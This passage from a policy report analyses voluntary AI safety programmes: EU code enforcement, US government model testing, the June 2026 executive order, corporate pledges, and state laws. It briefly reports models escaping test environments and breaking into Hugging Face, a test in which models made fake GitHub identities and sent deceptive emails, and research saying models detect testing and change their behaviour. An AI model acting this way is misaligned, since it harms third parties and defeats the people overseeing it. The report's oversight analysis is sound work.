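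It is less certain that the AI Office has the capacity to do this. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. A small staff makes refusing the code less risky, because a company is less likely to face the extra scrutiny that the FAQ describes. It also gives the AI Office a reason to prefer signatories, because their measures are easier to check against a common text.

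The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, says the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented theft of their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. She says the Commission did not send requests to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them.

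This is the best available hint that signing makes a difference. Signatories had a regular way to stay in contact with the AI Office, which chairs their taskforce. But Virkkunen did not name the companies that received requests or say that signatories had received fewer. Large developers may have been in close contact with the Commission because of their size rather than because they signed.

The copyright questions followed a different test, which did not depend on whether a company had signed the code. They went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

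In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, describes the regulator's approach before August as very cooperative. He infers from the requests that the AI Office expects a company either to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If he is right, a company that declines to sign still has to do much of what signatories promise.

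The Commission has still questioned companies that signed the code. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the whole code, for more details about recent safety incidents. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. Because the incidents prompted these questions, the questions don't show that signatories receive more scrutiny than other companies.

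One of the incidents also raises doubts about how well the reporting duty works. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. According to another Euractiv headline, OpenAI notified the EU under the Act, so the dispute may be about timing.

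In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies themselves declare. Signing the code does not solve this problem, because a signatory also writes its own framework and reports.

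It is too early to say whether signatories behave more safely than other developers. The companies that signed may have been more careful to begin with, and the Commission has not published its assessments of them. The Act also gives developers until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply, so some of the models to be compared do not yet have to meet the rules.

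## Voluntary government testing of AI models in the United States

The United States has no federal law like the EU AI Act's provision letting the European Commission demand access to a model, so government testers usually see a new model before its release only if the developer agrees. Most of the largest developers have signed agreements to allow this with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce's standards agency, NIST.

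### Who has signed

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on May 5, 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

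Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier developer was now taking part, but its list of five included Microsoft and left out Meta. Four of the five frontier developers named at the start had signed.

In June 2026 the government was urging Meta to share its models too, according to *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* (Moon, 2026). *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that Meta hoped to sign an agreement soon. No signed agreement seems to have been announced since, and the reason for the delay is unclear.

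### What a developer hands over and what can follow

An agreement lets CAISI evaluate a model before release and test it again afterwards. Developers often supply a version with reduced or removed safeguards. The ordinary version should refuse to help with a cyberattack, so testing only that version could hide how much the model would help someone who got past the refusals. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

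Testing an unguarded model is risky, and a developer that hands one over depends on the testers to contain it. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, which does similar work, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off some of their safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities on the software platform GitHub and sending deceptive emails.

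NIST has not published the agreements, and its announcement did not name the models tested or give any results, so outsiders cannot tell how well the terms protect a company from enforcers, litigants, rivals and the public. Enforcers are probably the hardest to guard against, because evaluators come from across the government.

NIST's announcement mentions no power to block a release. If a test goes badly, CAISI can tell the developer, which may then fix the problem. NIST calls this "driving voluntary product improvements". But parts of the government that do have powers over the company may also learn the result, including CAISI's parent department, the Department of Commerce, which controls exports.

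### The executive order of June 2, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, traces the president's June order on AI to that announcement. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a new procedure.

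They first had to develop a classified benchmark to measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and decide what level of ability a model would need to qualify as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials. A developer can ask for a decision while it is still building the model.

If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can also choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The access must come with terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but the order left the details to a later framework.

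The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might not qualify. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

The order also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause prevents officials from using that section to create a licence, but it does not limit what they can do under other laws. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue merely because officials had ignored the clause.

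### Which release the 30 days come before

The order counts the 30 days back from when developers plan to "release such models to other trusted partners". *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the period the same way. Press reports often describe it as a review before a model's general release. For example, the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) refers to access before models are "released more broadly".

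The difference affects how long a public launch may have to wait. If a developer gives the government a model on September 1 and its trusted partners receive it on October 1, the public might get it on October 2 or in December, because the order sets no interval between the two releases. Thirty days is also a maximum, and the order has no provision for testers who need longer. It does not make release depend on their approval.

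Developers evidently cared how long this period was. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days.

### Two interventions before the framework was ready

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. In practice, Anthropic withdrew the models for all users.

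Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the decision was not based on any formal testing process or agreed threshold. Amazon had apparently reported a way around the model's safeguards. The legal basis was also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that export rules fit the case poorly, partly because the administration had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on a control list.

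Two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of partners, according to CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI complied but objected to making this normal practice. It argued that keeping the model from people who defend computer systems would leave critical infrastructure more vulnerable, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

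### The August framework

The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. The order had classified the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. An official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

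Officials presented the framework to companies at the White House on August 4. Nolan reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies attended and agreed to the arrangement. However, Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, says only that they "may choose" to take part. No official list of participants seems to exist, so it is unclear how firm the agreement was.

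Reports also differ on how much the companies knew beforehand. Axios reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that they and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting. Both could be true if the first three companies had seen a draft but not the final version.

Nolan's sources describe a framework for closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, although one source said neither condition was clearly defined. Under the framework, developers should submit a version as close to launch as possible. The government would keep it in a secure environment and log all access. The company's own employees might also have their access restricted during the review, which could hinder a developer that uses its unreleased models in its own work.

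| | CAISI agreements | Framework under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | CAISI, a civilian body, with experts from other agencies | The NSA decides which models qualify; officials from several agencies review them |
| Risks covered | National security risks in general | Cyber capabilities decide which models qualify |
| Timing | Before and after public release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
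| Power to block a release | None announced | None in the order |
| Full terms published | No | No |

*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the framework leaves out American companies' open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The exemption spares developers a delay, but it also removes a check on the models whose mistakes are hardest to correct, because a company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

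Some developers of open models were unhappy to be left out because they feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. Companies had stayed out of most of the earlier programmes by choice, but some worried that they might not be allowed to join this one.

### Which models have gone through it

No public record shows which models have gone through the framework since August. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed a new model in late September because of security concerns raised by its own researchers. The delay is therefore not evidence that the government's review worked.

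Meta's releases that autumn show how coverage could vary within one company. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, soon after launching Muse Wonder, a more advanced model that it kept proprietary. Muse Spark Open would fall outside the reported framework, while Muse Wonder could qualify if the NSA judged its hacking abilities strong enough. It is not publicly known whether Meta submitted Muse Wonder.

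### Why participation is high

Nobody has surveyed the companies on their reasons for signing, so the explanations rest mainly on timing and incentives.

Signing is probably a small burden for a large developer, because it already has lawyers and a testing team, and one agreement can cover many models. The largest developers can also discuss the terms directly with senior officials. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that Altman visited the White House in late July to talk about the voluntary tests and OpenAI's upcoming models. A smaller company may have to decide whether to join without having seen the framework.

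The tests may also be useful to developers. Government experts can see classified information about weapons and foreign hackers, so they may find dangers that a company's own staff would miss. This would explain why developers hand over versions of their models without safeguards. A company that wanted only good publicity would have little reason to do that. But since the results are secret, outsiders can't tell how often the tests have found something new.

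Government contracts give companies another reason to cooperate. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes technology companies pitching ideas to continue receiving federal contracts. But contracts cannot fully explain Anthropic's participation, because the company stayed in the testing programme despite being in a legal and political fight with the Defense Department since February 2026. It may have hoped to repair the relationship or valued the tests for their own sake.

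Fear of binding rules explains the timing of the early agreements less well. OpenAI and Anthropic signed while President Biden's 2023 order, which placed some requirements on AI companies, was in force. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but both companies stayed and renegotiated their agreements. The three companies that signed in May 2026 did so four weeks before the June order, although they may have known it was coming.

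The threat became much more credible after the export controls on Anthropic. It explains OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later, and perhaps Meta's stated wish to sign, better than it explains the original agreements. The small burden of signing and the benefits of a good relationship with the government seem enough to explain those agreements.

### Whether companies can still refuse

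The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in June that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to "harden into de facto standards of care". A standard of care is the level of caution a court expects from a reasonable company. Suppose criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer. If every major competitor had submitted its models for testing and this developer had not, the hospital's lawyers could argue that it was careless, even though no law required the tests.

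Ropes & Gray also warned of risks in joining. Developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, because the criteria are classified. They could also lose a competitive advantage if information about an unreleased model leaked. The order also set up a clearinghouse for information about software flaws, and a court might later require a company to disclose what it had shared there. Foreign developers may face objections at home to giving a model to an American intelligence agency.

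Other critics think the process is already compulsory in practice. The Center for American Progress calls it "voluntary" in name only, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes a de facto involuntary system of preapproval. Both cite the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6.

Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues, however, that the administration could not lawfully have created a licence without a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. This is a good argument about formal orders, but OpenAI complied with a request, and when a company complies, no judge decides whether the government could have forced it to.

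The argument that the system is compulsory is therefore stronger for the few most capable models than for the testing agreements as a whole. The government has shown that it can keep such a model off the market, at least for a time. But Meta apparently went without an agreement for months and still released new models.

The treatment of Anthropic also weakens the incentive to cooperate. The company had taken part in government testing since 2024, but this did not protect it from the export controls. In the inequality, s falls if a developer can pass the tests and still lose access to its customers because another office in the same department objects.

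### Signing an agreement and submitting a model

NIST's announcement says that the agreements "enable" testing before release, but it does not say whether developers must submit every model or how early they must do so. The count of 40 evaluations does not show this either, because it may include several tests of one model and tests carried out after release.

The public knows roughly how many companies have signed testing agreements, but not how many models they submit in time. For example, if five developers have signed agreements and together release ten models in a year, testers might see only six of them before release. Company participation would be 100%, but only 60% of the models would have been submitted. If three of those six arrived only two days before launch, testers would have enough time to examine just three models, or 30%.

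Submitting a model can also cost far more than signing. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $5m a day. If testers can examine an early version while the company prepares for launch, the review may cost almost nothing. If they need the final version and the launch has to wait, a 30-day review costs $150m. The 90 days in the May draft would have cost $450m, and the 14 days that some in the industry wanted, $70m. The reported request for versions close to launch makes the tests more accurate but a delay more likely.

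Britain's experience shows that regular cooperation does not guarantee access to the next model. Its AI Security Institute tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get access to the companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a new model.

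The companies may not have been reluctant to share their models with British testers. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the administration asked them to wait because it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. It dropped the request a few weeks later, in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

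## Public safety pledges by AI companies and how far they were kept

It is hard to tell whether AI companies have kept the public safety pledges they have signed since 2023, because outsiders usually have only the companies' own accounts of what they have done. Under a testing agreement, by contrast, government experts can examine a model themselves.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four commitments covered labels for AI-generated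 content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and the use of AI on major social problems. The White House attached no penalties and set up no way to monitor progress.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. The red-teaming commitment, for example, became three indicators: internal tests, external tests, and coverage of every risk the commitment named. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. A company earned a point only if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count.

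The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven original signers averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. Similarly, Performance Track members said they already met most of the program's requirements when they joined.

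The weakest area was the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The lower figure must be right, because three companies met two of the three indicators and two met one, for a total of eight points out of a possible 48, or about 17%.

### Why a low score may mean silence

Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company could guard its weights carefully and still score zero if it said nothing about how. It might have a good reason for saying nothing, since details of its defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they point out that at least one company had documented each of the three security measures. The others could probably have said more without helping thieves.

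Some commitments were also a poor fit for some companies. A promise to protect model weights has little relevance to a company that mostly builds products on other developers' models. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4, so a company that never built such a model could argue that it had no obligations under the text. The researchers still scored each company's main model.

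Other points were too easy to earn. Labelling of AI-generated content had the highest average, 92%, but half of the companies made no audio or image models, so they had nothing to label. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but the researchers could not tell whether members discussed risks there. The vague wording of the commitments also made scoring difficult. It is hard to say, for example, what would satisfy a promise to "advance privacy", and the two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the scores.

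The scores therefore measure how much a company documented, which can be more or less than what it did. A company that does 24 of the 30 things but publishes evidence for only 15 scores 50%, the same as a company that does only 15 and documents them all.

MIT Technology Review partially checked for this problem by asking the companies directly a year after the first signing, and six of the seven original signers replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found evidence of red-teaming, labelling and investment in safety research, but less progress on sharing information, rewarding outside reports and public reporting. The companies had a chance to describe unpublished work and still had less to show in these areas, so silence probably does not explain all the low scores. However, the replies were brief and self-reported.

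Neither exercise shows whether the commitments changed what companies did. For example, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, but a company that wants customers would do that without a pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after signing, partly to show what they did differently because of the pledge.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

A later pledge was easier to check because it required a document by a set date. In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. Each framework had to state the level of risk the company would consider intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

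Soon after the deadline, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signers. One of these, xAI's, was only a draft at the deadline. METR's December 2025 review still covered 12 companies.

The companies promised in the Seoul commitments to publish their frameworks, so a missing framework is better evidence of a broken promise than a low score on the 2023 commitments. But a published framework does not have to be demanding. Each company chooses its own limits and can relax them without openly breaking the Seoul commitments.

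### The White House accord of September 2026

The pledge that six companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026, also goes by the name "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
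- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer responds to recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta of cases in which models reached systems outside their test environments. The other layers guard against a company ignoring its own staff. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had disregarded employees' security concerns months before its models broke into Hugging Face. A board committee that heard such concerns might have intervened, but only if it was willing to overrule the executives who wanted to move faster.

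The accord originally had no penalties or dates. It has auditors report to the company's board, and the published summaries mention no duty to make the auditors' findings public. The 2023 commitments had the same weakness, although the accord is more specific about what companies should set up.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Audits may not be enough, either. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, and that full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this. An honest auditor could therefore approve controls that fail in ordinary use.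 Rost wrote before the accord, but the problem would apply to any outside evaluator.

### Who wrote it, and who stayed out

Meta had refused to sign the European code of practice, but it led the drafting of this pledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about it at a White House state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that the idea came from a conversation there with House Speaker Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the meeting, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support. Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting.

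The company that drafts a pledge can leave out anything it would find hard to do, which probably made signing easy for Meta. Zuckerberg may also have wanted to avoid something stricter. In August he had objected to President Trump about a proposed national AI regulator, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), relaying a Business Insider report. The proposal was modelled on FINRA, the industry body that polices American stockbrokers. Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to drop the plan, but argued that the regulator's members should share the president's light-touch approach. His objection fits the idea that the threat of regulation encourages companies to make voluntary commitments, but nobody has reported him giving that as his motive. He told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the industry would ever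 do.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the other companies agreed to the accord, but neither company signed, and neither seems to have given a reason. The companies may have wanted more time with a text that a competitor had circulated only days earlier, or disliked a particular term. They probably don't object to voluntary commitments in general, because both signed the 2023 commitments and the whole European code.

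### The Senate bill blocked on the same day

A few hours before the White House released the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have made some safety measures mandatory. The bill was called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives the most detailed account of a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce with the power to set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have had to write safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to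 national security.

Warner asked for unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal law to deal with the growing number of different state laws, and warned against legislating hastily. Brian Schatz, a Democratic co-sponsor, responded to the broader case for self-regulation by asking whether companies preparing to go public would really put safety ahead of their value.

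One influential senator opposed the bill, but the result doesn't show that most of the Senate did. At least one Republican, Josh Hawley, supports compulsory testing before release, and Cruz said he was working with colleagues from both parties on a separate bill about catastrophic risks. But those negotiations were going badly. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported the same morning that senators might not introduce a joint bill before the November elections.

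Cruz objected to Warner's bill before the White House published the accord, so the accord did not defeat the bill, but it may have made a later law less urgent. Outside the White House, Johnson praised the companies' principles but did not commit to legislation.

### Deadlines for the first steps

In early December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the six companies agreed to dates for putting the accord into practice (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Stan lists SpaceX as the sixth company, while the September reports named xAI, which Elon Musk also runs.

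| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

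These dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has announced a timetable by January 1. The other steps are harder to judge from outside. A company's internal minimum standards could be strict or trivial, and companies promise only to "aim" for a board meeting.

The schedule also doesn't say when the auditors must finish. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, agree that work will start in the summer, and receive the first report in 2028. It would have met its deadline, but its controls would have gone unexamined for more than a year. The commitments remain voluntary, so a company that misses a date faces criticism and perhaps the administration's displeasure, but no fine.

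### The Paris Call of November 2026

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed a separate pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, it commits them to outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord. Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, while Google and Meta signed only the accord. The United States and China did not join the Paris Call.

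The accord mainly covers how a company organises its own controls, whereas shared alerts could help other companies and governments respond to an incident. Alerts also carry more disclosure risk, because a company has to tell outsiders about its failures. That risk might have put off Google and Meta, but their reasons are unclear. The words "where appropriate" would have given them plenty of room to avoid outside testing.

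### Anthropic's change to its promise to pause

A company can also change the policy behind a pledge without withdrawing from the pledge. Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, before the Seoul commitments required one. In it, the company promised to pause training more capable models if the necessary safety measures were not ready. In February 2026, it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

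Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others with weaker protections continued. The least careful companies would then set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while trying to build it first. The statement's organisers cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week.

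Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable, but it was just as true in 2023. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and that disadvantage is greatest when rivals are close behind. If competition is a good enough reason to drop the promise, the promise offered little protection. It could still have been useful if other companies had made similar promises, since each would then have fallen less far behind by pausing. Once that looked unlikely, Anthropic would have had to pause alone and accept the full disadvantage.

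Companies sign pledges readily partly because they can leave or revise them later. The change shows that outsiders cannot rely on the pledges for the same reason.

### When publishing a framework becomes a duty

California removed part of this freedom with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A frontier developer whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, is above $500m must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1m per violation.

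SB 53 sets no minimum standard for how strict a framework must be and does not require a company to pause. A company may weaken its framework, but it must publish and explain any material change within 30 days. The law makes a company's promises enforceable until the company changes them. This could encourage companies to write vaguer promises, because precise ones are easier to break.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach to large developers. It is due to take effect in January 2027 and will require them to report incidents within 72 hours.

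Both laws leave out smaller companies. In California, a start-up with $50m in revenue would not have to publish a framework even if its model were as capable and as dangerous as the leading ones. Publishing would also be voluntary for a large company that reached the same capabilities with less computing power and had never trained a model above the computing threshold.

Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes a proposed federal version, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from one House Republican and one House Democrat.

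| Law or proposal | Main duties for the developers it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Warner's Senate bill | Write safety plans; give a federal board access to models 45 days before release | Blocked in September 2026 |
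| House discussion draft | Publish a safety framework; have outside audits twice a year; report critical incidents | Released in June 2026 |

The House draft goes further than the White House accord on audits because it sets how often they must happen and imposes penalties of up to $1m a day. But it would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, and civil society groups, labour groups and AI safety advocates have criticised this. The draft could strengthen or weaken the present rules, depending on which parts Congress keeps. If Congress overrode the state laws without adopting the federal duties, large developers could once again choose whether to publish a framework.

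## Which explanations hold, and what they predict for AI safety frameworks

If Congress let large AI developers choose again whether to publish a safety framework, their decisions would probably depend on the same things that led other firms to join or ignore voluntary programmes. The table compares the 12 programmes in the nine cases so far. M marks what researchers or officials measured or counted, S marks what firms or people who work with them said, and I marks an inference from the programme's terms or history. Uncertainty means doubt about the terms or about whether the benefit will arrive. Regulatory threat includes laws already in force that a firm would face if it declined to join. For the three AI programmes, uptake is the number that joined out of five frontier developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI).

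| Programme | Uptake | Entry cost | Disclosure risk | Lock-in | Uncertainty | Buyer demand | Regulatory threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update plans for AI devices | 5.4% (M) | Moderate (S) | Low (I) | Low (I) | Moderate (S) | None seen (I) | None seen (I) |
| Project XL | About 50 organisations (M) | High (M) | Moderate (I) | Moderate (I) | High (M) | None seen (I) | Weak (I) |
| Performance Track | 547 facilities (M) | Low for members (S) | Moderate (M) | Low (I) | Moderate (I) | Weak (I) | Weak (I) |
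| Device factory appraisals | 24 companies (M) | Moderate (S) | High (S) | Low (I) | Moderate (S) | None seen (I) | None seen (I) |
| Voluntary genomic data | Just over 50 submissions (M) | Low (I) | High at first (S) | Low (I) | High at first (S) | None seen (I) | Weak (I) |
| Plantwide emission caps | About 70 plants (M) | High (S) | Low (I) | High (S) | High (S) | None seen (I) | None seen (I) |
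| Habitat conservation plans | 243 permits by 1998 (M) | High (I) | Low (I) | High until 1994 (I) | High until 1994 (I) | None seen (I) | Strong (I) |
| Part 53 reactor licence | None apparent (I) | High (I) | Low (I) | Moderate (I) | High (S) | None seen (I) | None seen (I) |
| Engineered crop consultations | Nearly all (S) | Low (M) | Low (I) | Low (I) | Low (I) | Moderate (S) | Weak (I) |
| European AI code | 3 of 5, plus xAI in part (M) | Low (I) | Low (I) | Low (I) | Moderate (S) | Weak (I) | Strong (I) |
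| US government AI testing | 4 of 5 (M) | Low (I) | Moderate (I) | Low (I) | High (I) | Moderate (I) | Weak, then strong (I) |
| White House accord | 5 of 5 (M) | Low (I) | Low (I) | Low (I) | High (S) | Weak (I) | Weak (I) |

The evidence on causes is much thinner than the evidence on uptake. Of the 72 cells that describe possible causes, only four contain measurements, and three of those come from the two EPA programmes. The ratings are rough, and the 12 programmes differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one cause. An explanation deserves more weight if it holds in several industries and its exceptions make sense.

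### Explanations that survive the comparison

Entry cost best explains which programmes companies joined. Project XL, plantwide caps and Part 53 were difficult or expensive to enter and attracted few firms, while crop consultations and the three AI programmes cost little to join and attracted most of the leading companies. There are two exceptions. The genomic data channel cost little, but few companies used it because it did little for those that wanted a genetic test on their label. Habitat plans were expensive but became popular because landowners without one could lose the use of their land. Comparing the cost of entry with what participants gain over the default route explains both exceptions.

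Uncertainty also holds up as an explanation, but it seems to deter firms mainly when they must invest heavily before the terms are clear. AI developers signed testing agreements and the White House accord while important terms were secret or unsettled. They risked little, since signing required little money or work and they could probably leave if the terms turned out badly. A reactor developer that chooses Part 53, by contrast, may risk years of work.

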